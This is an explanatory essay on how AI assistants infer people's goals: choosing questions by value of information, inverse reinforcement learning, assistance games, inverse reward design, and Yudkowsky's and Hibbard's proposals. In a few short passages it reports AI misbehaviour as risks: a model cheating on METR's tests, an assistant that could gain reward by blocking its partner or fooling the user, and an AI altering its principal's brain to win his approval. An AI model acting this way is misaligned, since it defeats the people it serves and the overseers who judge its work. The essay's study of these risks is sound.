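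Chajewska and colleagues gave up on measuring all of a patient's utilities. Their program starts with a probability distribution over utilities, learned from other patients. It asks the gamble question whose answer would most improve its recommendation, updates the distribution, and often asks about a different outcome next. It stops when it estimates that its current recommendation is, on average, worse than the best strategy for the patient by less than a chosen threshold.

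They tested the program on utilities that earlier researchers had recorded from 51 pregnant women, each time learning the distribution from four fifths of the women and trying it on the rest. With a loose threshold, the program asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and its advice fell short of the best by an average of 0.01 to 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale. A stricter threshold took 5.9 to 9.0 questions and reduced the average shortfall to between 0.001 and 0.015. So few questions were enough because the program only had to know a woman's preferences well enough to choose between the tests. However, the worst recommendation with the loose threshold fell short by 0.28. The answers also came from recorded utilities, so the experiment didn't measure how the program would perform if women got tired or misunderstood a question.

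Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gave each question a penalty and allowed for wrong answers, as in Ana's case. He also showed that judging questions one at a time can lead to very poor results. His example is abstract, but it can be pictured as a holiday. Six towns lie in a ring around a lake. A traveller would love two neighbouring towns, worth about 0.95 each, and dislike the other four, worth about 0.05 each, but her travel agent has no idea which two. The agent can offer her either one of six tours, each ending at random in one of two neighbouring towns, or a decent hotel elsewhere, worth about 0.75.

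At the start, each lake tour is worth only 0.35 on average. If the agent asks about one town and she says she would love it, two pairs of towns remain possible, and the best tour is worth 0.725, still less than the hotel. No single answer can change the booking, so an agent that looks one question ahead gives every question a value of zero, asks nothing and books the hotel. Yet three questions, if she answers them correctly, are always enough to find the right pair and a tour worth 0.95. After deducting Boutilier's 0.02 per question, she would be at least 0.14 better off than with the hotel.

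Boutilier's remedy was to plan the whole interview at once, treating it as a sequence of decisions in which early answers make later questions useful. This takes far more computation. His program did most of it in advance using rough approximations, so it sometimes went in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

The assistants from Dong and colleagues and from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues still look only one answer ahead, so they too could settle for the hotel. An assistant that chose questions by information gain would at least start asking, since every answer about a town gives it some information. That is a good reason to use information gain when only several answers together would change a decision, or when the system doesn't yet know which decisions it will face.

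### Training a model to interview

To calculate the value of a question, an assistant needs to know how probable each goal is and how a person with that goal would answer. Chajewska and colleagues got this information from a database of patients. In *Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys*, the essayist Gwern Branwen proposes training a language model to learn it, so that the model can interview anyone about their personality, values and tastes.

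Branwen doubts that simply prompting a model to ask good questions will work well. He thinks that models are still poor at judging what information they lack, and that their training text contains very few examples of a model interviewing someone efficiently. A model told to ask questions might imitate a stereotypical psychoanalyst, and there is no reason to expect a psychoanalyst's questions to be the most informative. Ordinary personality tests don't solve the problem either, because they use the same questions for everyone and assume no prior knowledge of the person.

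Some evidence supports his doubt. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that general reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased, and Dong and colleagues got uneven results from simply telling a model to ask when necessary. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes the ability to notice missing information as underdeveloped in such systems, and trains a model to ask for it. These findings are evidence only against the prompts the researchers tried, and a better prompt might do better.

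Branwen's method starts with a large collection of psychological tests in which each answer carries an ID for the person who gave it. A model trained on this data learns to predict people's answers and to identify who gave a set of answers. This provides a way to score questions, because the more an answer raises the probability the model assigns to the right ID, the more it has revealed about that person.

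A program can then search one respondent's answers for the question that raises this probability most, then the best one to follow it, and so on until the model has more or less identified the person. This produces a short, very informative interview made from real answers. Branwen would build many such interviews and retrain the model to imitate them. The finished model should then adapt its questions to a stranger's answers, and each new interview would add to the training data.

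So far the model can ask only questions that appear in existing tests. Branwen does not expect it to start inventing good ones by itself, so he would have it make up perhaps 10,000 people and simulate their answers to new questions. These questions could come from anywhere, including every sentence that ends in a question mark in a large collection of web text. The program would then search the answers for the best interviews, as before. If no question ever appeared twice, the model would have to learn to make up informative questions.

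*Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system close to the first stage. It used a language model trained on the past answers of survey respondents and students, and chose each new question by simulating how the person might reply. Its advantage over random questions was largest when predicting answers that fewer than 30% of people give, which is encouraging for people with unusual preferences. But this system, too, could choose only from a fixed pool of questions. *VISTA* (2026) describes a more recent system that picks survey questions by how much they should reveal about the answers it must later predict, and stops earlier with some people than with others.

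One weakness in Branwen's plan is that his search has access to each respondent's answer before it picks the question. If a woman is terrified of flying, the search will put a question about flying near the start of her interview, although most people would give an unremarkable answer. A model that imitates these interviews may ask about rare traits too often. Wang and colleagues avoid this by averaging over the replies a new person might give.

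Branwen's score also rewards questions that tell people apart, even when the answers don't show what those people want. Ana's passport number would identify her perfectly but wouldn't help the assistant decide which flight to book. Personality tests don't include questions like this, but a model that learns to invent its own questions might ask them.

### What questions cost

If Ana is asleep when the assistant writes to her, both flights may sell out before she replies. A perfectly reliable answer brings the expected value to 9.7, but only if seats are still available. Booking the night flight immediately has an expected value of 7.0, so it is the better choice if the chance that both flights sell out is higher than about 28%.

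Questions also tire people. Dong and colleagues assign every question the same penalty, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Chajewska and colleagues suggest more realistic penalties, larger for a hard choice than an easy one, and smaller for a follow-up on the same subject than for a change of topic. Fatigue probably also makes answers less reliable, so the tenth question may burden Ana more than the first and be less useful. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues sensibly let the user set the penalties, but few people know how much better a flight would have to be to justify answering a question.

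Even when the penalty for asking is fixed, the assistant has to estimate the value of each question, and its estimate can be wrong. When Dong and colleagues set a very high penalty per question in a guessing game, their assistant scored −0.96, while one that never asked would have scored 0.

An AI can ask fewer questions if it starts with better guesses about the user. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) proposes a fixed set of imaginary people and uses a language model to predict how each would answer, so a few replies are enough to match a new user to one of them. A user who resembles none of them will get a poor match.

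Asking can also intrude on privacy. Dong and colleagues warn that resolving an ambiguity can mean asking for sensitive information, such as medical symptoms, and they want systems to collect no more than they need and to let users refuse. Ana may also have a commercial reason to refuse. If she tells the agency's assistant that she must arrive rested, the agency learns that she would probably pay more for the day flight. Boutilier pointed out in 2002 that a system that serves its owner's profit can use what it learns about a customer's preferences, and he suggested that customers might then try to hide them. The interview works only if Ana believes that the assistant will use her answers on her behalf.

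Finally, an interview can miss a subject that neither side thinks to raise. The value of a question depends on which candidate goals the assistant considers. If it considers only price and rest, it will assign no value to asking whether anyone is travelling with her, and it will never find out about the colleague on the day flight. Dong and colleagues restrict their assistant to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions to keep the calculation manageable, which makes such discoveries less likely. "Is there anything else I should know?" might reveal the colleague, but the assistant can't value that question without some idea of the possible answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues partly address this by having a language model propose new candidate goals as the conversation continues.

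Irving and Askell have a more ambitious idea, in which two AI systems debate an answer in front of the person, who decides which gave the more true and useful information. In their example, one debater argues that a traveller should go on holiday to Alaska and the other argues for Bali. The first points out that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller may not have thought about the passport, and no question about her preferences would have brought it up. But a debater can raise only information it has or can find, so neither will mention Ana's colleague unless her messages or calendar contain some trace of him.

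## The case for inferring goals from behaviour

Suppose Ana paid extra for a day flight on each of her last five trips. Her choices strongly suggest that she cares about more than price, and she provided this evidence without answering any questions. Stuart Russell wants machines to learn people's goals from this kind of evidence. He counts what people say and write as behaviour too.

### Russell's three principles

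In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell repeats three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*:

1. A machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

The second principle has little effect without the third. Russell points out that a machine that will never learn more about a person's goal can average over the possibilities and treat the result as a fixed goal. Ana's assistant does this when it scores the flights at 7.0 and 5.5 and books the night flight. Its uncertainty would change what it does only if it could get more evidence, because then it would have a reason to look, ask or wait.

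Russell relies on behaviour because people often can't state what they want. He compares them to English speakers, who can tell "cat" from "cut" by ear but can't write down the acoustic rule. When people do try to state a goal, they leave things out. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that if you ask people what they want from a self-driving car, they say "collision avoidance". But in San Francisco she has often been stuck behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind.

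Statements still count as evidence. Russell would have a robot treat even a numerical reward from a person as a possibly inaccurate clue to her preferences, and Ana's instruction can be treated the same way. Suppose her two candidate goals are equally likely before she types anything, and that 70% of travellers who care only about price would type "cheapest", as would 30% of those who want rest. Once she types it, the probability that she cares only about price is 0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7, which is what her assistant started with. The 30% accounts for the possibility that she worded her request badly.

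Evidence of how people behave is also plentiful. Russell points to the vast amount of writing and film about people doing things and other people reacting, which a machine can study without taking up anyone's time. He expects companies to want machines to learn what people value, since one domestic robot that cooked the family cat for dinner could put the whole industry out of business.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

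In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes someone's behaviour and looks for the reward that would explain it. Russell proposed the idea in 1998 and developed it with the computer scientist Andrew Ng.

To work backwards, the system needs a model of how goals lead to choices. The simplest model has people always choose what is best for them. A common alternative lets them make random mistakes, but fewer when more is at stake:

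P(a | U) ∝ exp(β × U(a))

Here P(a | U) is the probability that a person with goal U chooses action a, and U(a) is how much that action is worth to her. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp is the exponential function. The number β measures how reliably she chooses the action worth most to her. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at very high values she almost never makes a mistake.

Suppose that each of Ana's earlier trips offered the same two kinds of flight, with the same worths as before, and that her assistant starts from 0.7 and 0.3. This is what it would learn from one purchase of a day flight:

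| β | Chance that she buys the day flight if she cares only about price | Chance that she buys it if she wants rest | Probability of "price" after one such purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 23% | 86% | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 99.99% | 0.006 |

With β at 0.2, a single purchase changes the booking, because the day flight scores 7.1 and the night flight 3.9. Five purchases in a row reduce the probability of "price" to about 0.003. With β at 1, one purchase makes the assistant almost certain of what Ana wants. The purchase is the same in every row, so the assistant's confidence depends heavily on an assumption about how well Ana chooses.

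More observation can clear up some ambiguities. Quanta Magazine describes a two-armed robot at the University of Texas at Austin that watches a person put a fork to the left of a plate. After one demonstration, it can't tell whether forks go to the left of plates or on that particular spot on the table, but it can after a few more.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find two flaws in a robot that simply watches people and adopts the reward it infers. First, a robot that watches someone get coffee in the morning may learn to want coffee itself. That is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of serving the person, whatever she turns out to want. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes the person does her task efficiently, as if the robot weren't there. Somebody who wanted a robot to learn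 to make coffee would instead explain the steps, show it where the spare supplies are, and let it try, even if the first cups were bad.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore model the situation as a game with two players, a person and a robot. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions. Only the person knows θ, the numbers that describe what she wants, while the robot starts with a probability for each possible θ. At every step, both players receive the same reward,

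R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state of the world, a_H is the person's action and a_R is the robot's. Each tries to make the expected total of these rewards as large as possible. Later rewards may count for less. The robot is therefore trying to maximise a quantity that it can't calculate for certain, and the person is better off if it knows more.

A small example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows how teaching arises even though the definition doesn't mention it. A person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

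Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one staple and one paperclip, worth 1.00. But the robot then infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, for a total of 92 × 0.51 = 46.9. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she has no strong preference and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. She loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains about 4 overall. She should make two staples only when 92 × (1 − θ) is more than 51, so when θ is below 41/92, or about 0.45. By the same reasoning, she should make two paperclips only when θ is above 51/92, or about 0.55.

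Questions arise in the same way. Asking Ana what she cares about is one of the assistant's possible actions, and answering is one of hers. Both gain from the exchange because a better booking is good for both. Like her calendar, her past purchases make a question less valuable. With β at 0.2, a perfectly reliable answer is worth 2.7 before the assistant has seen any purchases, 2.3 after it has seen one daytime flight and 0.02 after five. If the burden of answering is 0.5, the assistant should question a new customer but not Ana. Interviewing and watching are therefore both ways to play the assistance game, and an assistant that can do both has no reason to give up either.

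To test whether teaching helps in a larger task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a person steering a robot around a grid before the robot had to act alone. A simulated expert went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A simulated teacher visited both good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, robots that had watched the teacher did better on every measure than robots that had watched the expert. They did best when they expected the teacher to be right most of the time but not always. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many goals that would lead to the same perfect path.

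No real people took part, and the theory's best solutions assume that both players can agree on a joint strategy beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that nobody can program the human half. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve such games that doesn't require the person to be perfectly rational. In the paper's larger problems, the simulated person still taught, and the robot did better because it interpreted her actions as teaching. A real customer who doesn't know that her assistant treats her purchases as lessons may teach it something she didn't intend.

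### A stated goal as evidence

Writing down a goal is also a form of behaviour, and a robot can learn from what the designer wrote. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should interpret a stated reward in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to stay off the grass where possible. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt and writes a reward that works well there. She never thought of lava, so the reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight into lava when it encounters some.

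The alternative is to ask which true goals would have led Alice to write that reward. The paper assumes that she tends to choose a reward that produces good behaviour on her test maps:

P(stated reward | true goal) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in testing)

The test maps contain no lava, so a goal that forbids lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour there. Her stated reward is equally likely under both goals, so it gives the robot no information about lava, though it gives plenty about grass, which is on the maps.

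The same reasoning could help Ana's travel agency. Suppose it tested the rule "book the cheapest" only on routes where every flight was non-stop. There, "book the cheapest without a long wait" would have produced identical bookings, so the agency's choice of the shorter rule is no evidence that its customers don't mind waiting. An assistant that reasoned this way wouldn't take the rule as permission to book Ana the €165 ticket with an eleven-hour wait. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) similarly allows that the true goal may not be among the rewards a designer can write down.

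The robot can know that it is unsure about lava and still enter it. Suppose that a shortcut through the lava saves 4 points, and the robot thinks that touching lava is equally likely to lose 100 points or gain 100. Those two outcomes average to zero, so a robot that maximises expected value takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot consider a sample of plausible goals and choose the path with the best worst case, which leads it around the lava.

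The method was tested by training a robot on simulated maps with no lava, then counting how often it touched lava on maps that were 5% lava. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. It still touched lava much less often than a robot that took the stated reward literally. Every method did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted terrain into grass, dirt and target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

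However, caution can also rule out good options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar lava. With Ana's two candidate goals, the night flight is worth 0 in the worst case and the day flight is worth 4. An assistant that planned for the worst case would book the day flight for every customer it had any doubt about, including the seven in ten who want the cheap ticket. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the long-term answer to be follow-up questions to the designer, which again makes interviewing part of the method.

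### Telling goals from mistakes

All these methods depend on some assumption about how people choose. Ana's five daytime flights are good evidence that she wants rest if she chooses well, but she might not choose well.

| What Ana wants | How she chooses | What she buys | What would serve her best |
|---|---|---|---|
| To arrive rested | She picks the flight that suits her | Day flight | Day flight |
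| The lowest price | She clicks on the first flight listed, which is always a day flight | Day flight | Night flight |

Both rows predict every purchase, so seeing her buy more day flights would not help the assistant decide between them. It could list the night flights first and see what she buys. If she still buys day flights, the explanation in the second row fails, but other explanations could still fit. For example, she may care only about the total cost of the trip and wrongly expect a night flight to require an expensive hotel room.

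Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is general. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward that represents what she wants and p is a "planner" that turns the reward into behaviour and contains all her biases and errors. The observer sees only the behaviour. Even an observer who knows exactly what she would do in every situation can fit any reward to her behaviour by choosing a suitable planner. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the behaviour she actually shows.

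When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that this preference doesn't help to infer a person's goals. One very short explanation is that she wants nothing and simply behaves as she does. Another is that her only wish, at every moment, is to do what she is doing. Both are hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself. The explanation that people would find reasonable has to include how strong each of her biases is and when it applies, so it is probably longer, and preferring the simplest explanation would then count against the right one.

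Preferring simpler explanations can't even rule out the opposite of the truth. If "Ana wants R and plans well" fits her behaviour, then so does "Ana wants the opposite of R and plans as badly as possible", which takes only a few more symbols to write. On that second reading, Ana wants to arrive exhausted but keeps buying the flights that tire her least. The formula for noisy choices shows the same thing, because exp(β × U) equals exp((−β) × (−U)).

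Parts of the argument are uncertain. A program's length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable one. They argue mostly informally that sensible explanations are complex, and they call this claim a conjecture. But the result that any reward can fit any behaviour doesn't depend on the choice of language or on the conjecture. It means that Russell's third principle is not enough on its own, because a machine can infer what someone wants from their behaviour only if it already has some idea of how people go wrong.

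Russell anticipated part of the difficulty, observing that when two people play chess, one of them usually loses, "but not on purpose". A machine that assumed people intend every result of their actions would conclude that the loser wanted to lose.

### Replies to the objection

People face the same problem when they infer one another's goals, and they mostly solve it. Nobody who saw Ana board a day flight would think she wanted to be exhausted. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what the paper calls normative assumptions, about what others are likely to want and what counts as a sensible choice, and that people can't have learned these from observation alone. They propose finding a small set of these assumptions, building them into the machine, and letting it learn the rest from data.

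Random error, as in the formula with β, is the most common such assumption, and it is too simple. Researchers have found that people's mistakes follow patterns. In a study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. If a machine's model allows only for random slips, the machine will tend to treat a repeated mistake as a preference. Other researchers have programmed in particular biases, such as giving too little weight to the future, and had the machine estimate the bias and the goal together. This works better when people really have those biases, but a wrong model can make a machine very confident in a conclusion that is badly wrong. Ana's assistant would be in that position if it set β at 1 and she was clicking on whatever came first.

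Asking Ana a question can also help distinguish the two explanations in the table. Suppose they are equally likely, and the assistant asks whether she cares more about price or rest. If she gives the right answer four times in five and says "price", the probability of the second explanation rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a change that no number of purchases could have produced. Her clicks and answers go wrong for different reasons, since the order of a list affects what she clicks on but probably not how she answers.

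The theorem still applies here, because an answer is also behaviour and "four times in five" is an assumption about error. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. But the assumption is modest, and the agency can check part of it by asking customers the same question twice in different words.

A person can also supply judgement by ranking examples. Scott Niekum, who runs the Texas laboratory with the fork-laying robot, told Quanta Magazine about a method in which people show a robot several attempts at a task, ranked from worst to best. The robot looks for what becomes more common as the attempts improve. It can learn to do better than any demonstration, because the ranking shows which parts of the behaviour were mistakes.

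### A building assistant in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved only small assistance games, with around ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10^400. In it, a person and an AI assistant build a house together in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the person can see the transparent blueprint of the finished house. Both gain a point when either of them places or removes a block correctly, and both lose a point when either does so incorrectly.

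A standard reinforcement-learning method failed at this because most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building. Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search program uses those estimates to plan. With the same simulated partner, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the partner's actions from about 200 to 158.

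The assistant also needed a realistic partner to train with, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared several models of how people build. The prediction errors below are for people building alone.

| Model of the person | Error in predicting real people's actions | Share of the house built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward (standard method) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Maximises reward (with search) | 6.85 | 100% |
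| Imitates recorded people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates people and plans ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The models that maximise reward are much too good at building and predict real people badly. The best assistants came from training with models that combined imitation and planning. This supports the reply that machines need a realistic account of human error. Laidlaw and colleagues got theirs by recording five people building 18 houses from blueprints. They could learn how people fall short of a goal because they already knew the goal, whereas nobody has a full description of what Ana wants from a trip.

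Sixteen people then tried the finished assistant. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human player, and with an AI that had learned to imitate the expert. Imitating experts is also the first stage in training most chatbots to be helpful. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the human expert's helpfulness at 4.0, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the imitator's at 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, when it had built walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

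Sixteen people is a small sample, and a Minecraft house is an unusually clear goal. The assistant also couldn't ask questions, since both players could only move, place or break blocks, or do nothing. So the experiment is good evidence that an assistant can learn a complicated goal by watching and accepting corrections, but it doesn't show how much asking would add.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to language models, which could ask the user questions. Each chat message would be a move in the game. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. Because the reward would depend on the whole conversation, the assistant would have a reason to ask what the user meant. It would also gain less by fooling the user, since the judge would know the real task.

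For programming, they propose using hidden tests as the goal. That would make the goal a proxy again, and a model trained in this game could earn its reward by cheating, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on some of METR's tests.

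## The case for asking what people would want on reflection

An assistant that questions Ana or studies her purchases learns what she wants now, which may be based on a mistake. Suppose she buys day flights, and answers "rest" in the interview, because she believes she can't sleep on planes. Years ago, however, her fitness watch recorded her sleeping soundly on two night flights. Her answer and purchases correctly show what she wants now, but she would choose the night flight if she knew what the watch recorded.

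*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), starts from a similar case. Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he guesses it is in box A and asks for that one. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition", as Yudkowsky uses the word, is box B, because he would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was. Someone who hands him box A because he asked for it hasn't really helped him. A better helper might leave the choice to Fred, by telling him to ask for B or letting him look inside both boxes, or might make the choice for him, by giving him B or quietly moving the diamond into A.

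People can be wrong about values as well as about facts like the contents of a box. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the example of ancient Greeks choosing a superintelligence's goal. They would have told it to promote personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle. Asking them what they wanted wouldn't have helped, since they would sincerely have given the same answer. Yudkowsky points out that slavery once seemed normal, and that people a few years from now may find some common practice of today just as horrifying. A machine powerful enough to run the world according to people's present wishes could make such errors permanent.

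A machine that kept asking people what they wanted would adjust as the Greeks' descendants changed their minds, so the argument is strongest against goals that nobody can revise. But a very powerful machine that promoted glorious deaths in battle would also influence what those descendants believed.

Yudkowsky adds an argument from fairness. He imagines terrorists who are about to build a superintelligence and are careful enough to fear that they are wrong about something important. Telling them to adopt his values would be useless, and he wouldn't accept theirs. He thinks both sides could accept the advice to rely on what everyone would want if they were wiser, and he concludes that he should follow it himself.

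### Coherent extrapolated volition

His proposal, usually shortened to CEV, is that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if four things were true of people:

- They knew more. Fred would ask for box B.
- They thought faster. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a much simpler way after another week's thought.
- They were more the people they wish they were. Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow it. A Fred who had outgrown it would be horrified by the plan, so the AI disregards it.
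- They had grown up further together. People change their minds through contact with others, so the AI has to model them in company.

Arbital traces the idea to work in moral philosophy, including the "ideal adviser" theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton. In these theories, what is good for someone is roughly what a fully informed version of that person would recommend.

The AI would need to model each person's mind and estimate how these changes would affect it. Yudkowsky suggests three measures of how much to trust the estimate. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is. "Muddle" is how much the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if there were none. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is today. Ana's distance is short, because she would probably agree as soon as she saw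 the data from her watch.

"Coherent" refers to strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, where those wishes are clear and predictable and nobody strongly objects. This differs from a majority vote, because a firm, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Making something specific happen should also require much more agreement than preventing something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will treasure cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. Yudkowsky considers this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it.

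Yudkowsky expects a fair amount of agreement because many disputes depend on factual mistakes or bad reasoning that the first two changes would remove. He also thinks that goodwill adds up across people while hatreds cancel out. But more knowledge doesn't necessarily change what a person cares about. A contributor to the online discussion *free agents* mentions stories of sociopaths who, when people tried to teach them to care about others, learned to understand other people's values and used this to manipulate them. Yudkowsky says that only a fifth of humanity might turn out to care about kindness, and that the rest might then vote to exclude them.

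The AI is not supposed to force agreement where people's wishes fail to converge. If the future depends on decisions that humanity hasn't made yet, it should leave the options open and wait. If people's wishes as a whole are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should call a programmer or shut itself down safely. It may legitimately conclude that there is nothing humanity wants in this sense.

Yudkowsky changed part of the plan within two days of writing it, deciding that CEV should serve mainly as a first step. It would ask people's wiser selves what kind of system they wanted and then replace itself with that system. The result might be a constitution, or no AI at all. He came to see his rules about coherence as guesses about what the later system might contain. CEV therefore specifies the question the machine should answer in much more detail than how it would calculate the answer.

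### Hibbard's simulated interview

Bill Hibbard, whose plan for machines that promote smiles had proved dangerous, later worked out a more concrete design in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012). He argues that only a powerful AI could learn human values accurately, but that a powerful AI is safe only if it already has them. His solution is to divide the work between two systems.

The first system observes people and builds a model of the world that includes each of them. It takes no actions of its own. To learn how people respond to an AI, it watches their conversations with many separate assistants of about human ability. It then chooses the program q with the highest score, where

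score(q) = P(history | q) × 4^(−length of q in bits)

The first part of the formula favours programs that make the observed history likely, and the second favours short ones. Suppose one program has Ana choose flights at random, while a longer one has her always buy the day flight. Her five daytime purchases have a probability of 1/32 under the first program and 1 under the second. Each extra bit divides the score by four, so the longer program scores higher if it needs two more bits (1/16 to 1/32) but lower if it needs three (1/64 to 1/32).

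Hibbard proves that this first system has no reason to report a false model, because its score depends only on past events, which its report cannot change.

The second system acts in the world, and uses the model to decide how. For each future it might bring about, it takes these steps:

1. It runs the model forward to that future.
2. It takes a second copy of the model, set to the present, and lets the Ana in that copy explore the future through an interactive simulation with pictures and sound.
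3. It asks her to rate the future from 0 to 1.
4. It averages her possible answers, weighted by how likely the model says each one is.

Suppose the modelled Ana explores the morning after a night flight. She rates it 0.2 in 60% of runs and 0.5 in the other 40%, so the average is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32. If the morning after a day flight averages 0.7, her ratings favour the day flight. With more than one person, the system also needs a formula to combine their ratings.

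A modelled person can judge far more futures than a living one has time for. She judges particular cases, so she doesn't have to state her values in general terms. Hibbard compares this to machine translation, which improved when programs learned from large samples of real language instead of linguists' rules.

The design also avoids some of the trouble that Armstrong and Mindermann found in inferring goals from behaviour. The second system only has to predict what Ana would answer, so it never has to separate her goals from her mistakes by examining the model's inner workings. The design still assumes that her answer expresses what she wants.

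The simulated interview idealises people much less than CEV does. The modelled Ana learns more about the consequences of each plan, but she doesn't reason better or become more like the person she wishes she were. If a prejudice lowers her rating of some future, the interview doesn't correct for it.

### Why the present person gives the rating

It might seem more natural to ask the Ana who lives in each future how she finds it. Hibbard considers this and rejects it, because people are part of the world that the AI acts on. It could raise their ratings by changing them. His book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, which gives a fuller account of the design, has a drawing of the problem: in Hibbard (2014), an AI operates on the brain of the man it works for, so that he will reward it whether or not it helps him. With invented ratings, the same choice for Ana might look like this:

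| Plan | Rating by the Ana of that future | Rating by the present Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Book the day flight | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Book the night flight and alter Ana so that everything pleases her | 1.0 | 0.05 |

If the future Ana gives the ratings, the AI alters her. Having the present Ana give them prevents this, because she sees what would happen to her and rejects it. For the same reason, the system counts only the ratings of people who already exist, so it gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please.

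But relying on people as they are now raises the problem of the Greeks again. Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. If the Americans of 1800 had rated that future in a simulation, they might have voted against it.

Hibbard warns that people would regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world to serve "our old values". His system therefore relearns everyone's values at regular intervals. The updates are part of its definition, so it doesn't decide whether to make them. They let the goal follow people as they change, but between updates the system still steers towards futures that today's people like. Hibbard (2019) later compares his design with Russell's in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI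 Behaviors"*, and calls it an interesting question how people now would rate futures in which their own values had changed.

### Objections to extrapolating

An AI's answer about what people would want on reflection is hard to check. If it reports that a wiser humanity would want something appalling, people can't tell whether that reflects moral progress or a fault in the program. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and give a single yes or no. But a judge from 1800 might have rejected the world of 2000, and he thinks that even a very good future is certain to contain something that horrifies people today.

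His other safeguard is to trust no part of the system until it has proved better at its job than the programmers. That is feasible when the system extrapolates only a little from what a person wants now. Ana's assistant can predict that she will change her mind when she sees the data from her watch, then show her the data and find out. There is no comparable test for a prediction about centuries of moral growth.

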